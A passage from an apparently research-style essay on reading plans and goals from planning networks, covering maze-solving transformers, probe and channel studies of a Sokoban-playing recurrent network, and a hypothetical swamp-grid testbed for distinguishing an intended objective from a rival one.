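Networks that plan are promising subjects because researchers may be able to find a goal, or something that depends on it, in their internal states. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs an entire maze from a transformer's internal state at a single token. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) confirms that changing individual features of such representations affects the network's behaviour. These results show that a network represents the maze, but they don't establish what goal it pursues there.

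A network that plays Sokoban comes closer. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad move can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network with 1.29 million parameters on 900,000 levels, each a 10 × 10 grid with four boxes. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step.

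The researchers trained simple probes to read from the network's internal state which way each box would move. These probes predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers edited its state so that a probe would read a different direction. The box then moved in the chosen direction about 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases. The edits seemed to fail mainly when the new move would have got a box stuck.

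The plan also improved with time. Giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without them, it sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, although it lost points for every move. The extra steps removed about three quarters of these circles, which is good evidence that the network had been circling to gain time to plan.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without probes. The network's hidden state contains grids of numbers called channels, many of which correspond to a direction. A high value on a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network's weights extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps,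 so another path can form.

To test this account, the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps. The success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels erased does not explain the result. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks trained with different seeds.

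### What the Sokoban network shows about goals

The Sokoban network can also solve some levels larger than those it was trained on. Its original output stage accepts only 10 × 10 grids, so the 2024 team replaced it with a simpler one that works at any size. On a collection of difficult levels, the modified network solved 45% of those within the original size limits and 13% of those larger in both dimensions. It solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed at 16 × 16 and above, however much extra time it had.

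In the later study, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. This resembles Mohsenvand's correction of diluted attention. Strengthening the signal made the existing procedure work over a longer distance, which suggests the network had learned a suitable procedure but executed it too weakly. One level is too little evidence to say how far the correction works.

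Researchers can read a network's plan without knowing its objective. The 2024 team looked for an internal estimate of how good each plan was but found none. They also found no clear sign that the network generated several complete plans and chose the best, though they had low confidence that it did not. Another probe could partly predict which target the network would fill next, but editing that information changed the network's actions only about 5% of the time.

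The training also had only one named goal, putting boxes on targets, so there was no rival goal to distinguish it from. Taufeeque and colleagues offer the network as a simple system for studying what goal a model has. To make it a testbed in the sense above, researchers could mark every target square in training with a second feature, then separate the feature from the targets. They could examine whether the backward paths started from the targets or from the feature, and predict which one the network would pursue before testing it.

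### An illustration: the shortest way round a swamp

A hypothetical path task shows how the requirements work together. A network controls an agent on an *n* × *n* grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the exit is in the bottom right. A vertical strip of swamp, one square wide, lies between them, with a single dry gap *h* rows above the bottom. Each move takes one unit of time, and crossing the swamp takes 30 extra units. The agent gets a higher reward the sooner it reaches the exit.

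The two routes take

swamp: (*n* − 1) + 30,  gap: (*n* − 1) + 2*h*.

The intended objective is to take as little time as possible. The rival objective is to stay dry whenever there is a dry route, and to save time otherwise. In training, the grids range from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15, so the gap is at most 14 rows up. The detour then adds at most 28 units and is always faster than the swamp, so both objectives earn full reward. On larger grids, the gap can be more than 15 rows up. The swamp is then faster, and the two objectives lead to different routes.

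Some training grids would have a swamp with no gap, which the agent has to cross. Without that experience, an agent with the intended objective might avoid the swamp just because it overestimates the penalty for crossing. Other training grids would have a solid wall with two gaps instead of the swamp. The objectives favor the same behavior on both kinds of grid, so the training data remain ambiguous.

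After training, the researchers would use four kinds of 40 × 40 grid:

| Test grid | Least time | Stay dry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swamp, gap 10 rows up | gap, 59 units | gap, 59 units | check competence on large grids |
| Solid wall, gaps 18 and 25 rows up | nearer gap, 75 units | nearer gap, 75 units | check that it can compare long routes |
| Exit on the same side of the swamp as the start | straight to the exit | straight to the exit | detect a habit of heading for gaps |
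| Swamp, gap 25 rows up | swamp, 69 units | gap, 89 units | separate the two objectives |

If a network fails on the first kind of grid, its choice on the last kind is weak evidence about its objective. A network that tries to save time but underestimates long detours would also choose the gap on the last kind of grid, so its bad estimate could be mistaken for a wrong goal. That explanation is less likely if the network chooses correctly between two long detours when the wall is solid.

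The researchers could train 200 networks that differ only in their seeds. They would use 100 to look for internal signs of each objective, such as an estimate of how long each route takes. They would then examine the other 100 on small grids and record a prediction for each network before running any of them on large grids. If 30 of those 100 stayed dry on the large grids, someone who predicted "least time" for every network would be right 70% of the time. Predictions based on examining the networks would have to beat that score to be useful.

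The same set-up could be used to measure the effect of the training data. Detours of 28 units are only slightly faster than crossing the swamp, while detours of 2 units are much faster. Changing the proportions of long and short detours might change how many networks learned each objective, though both objectives would still earn full reward. Testing copies saved during training would show whether a preference for staying dry appeared early and whether it lasted.

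The choice of network would also matter, because Tong and colleagues' transformers often failed on paths longer than those in training, and similar networks might not pass the competence checks here. A recurrent network like the one that plays Sokoban seems a better candidate. If a network passed those checks but matched neither objective on the last kind of grid, the researchers would know that their list of possible objectives was incomplete.
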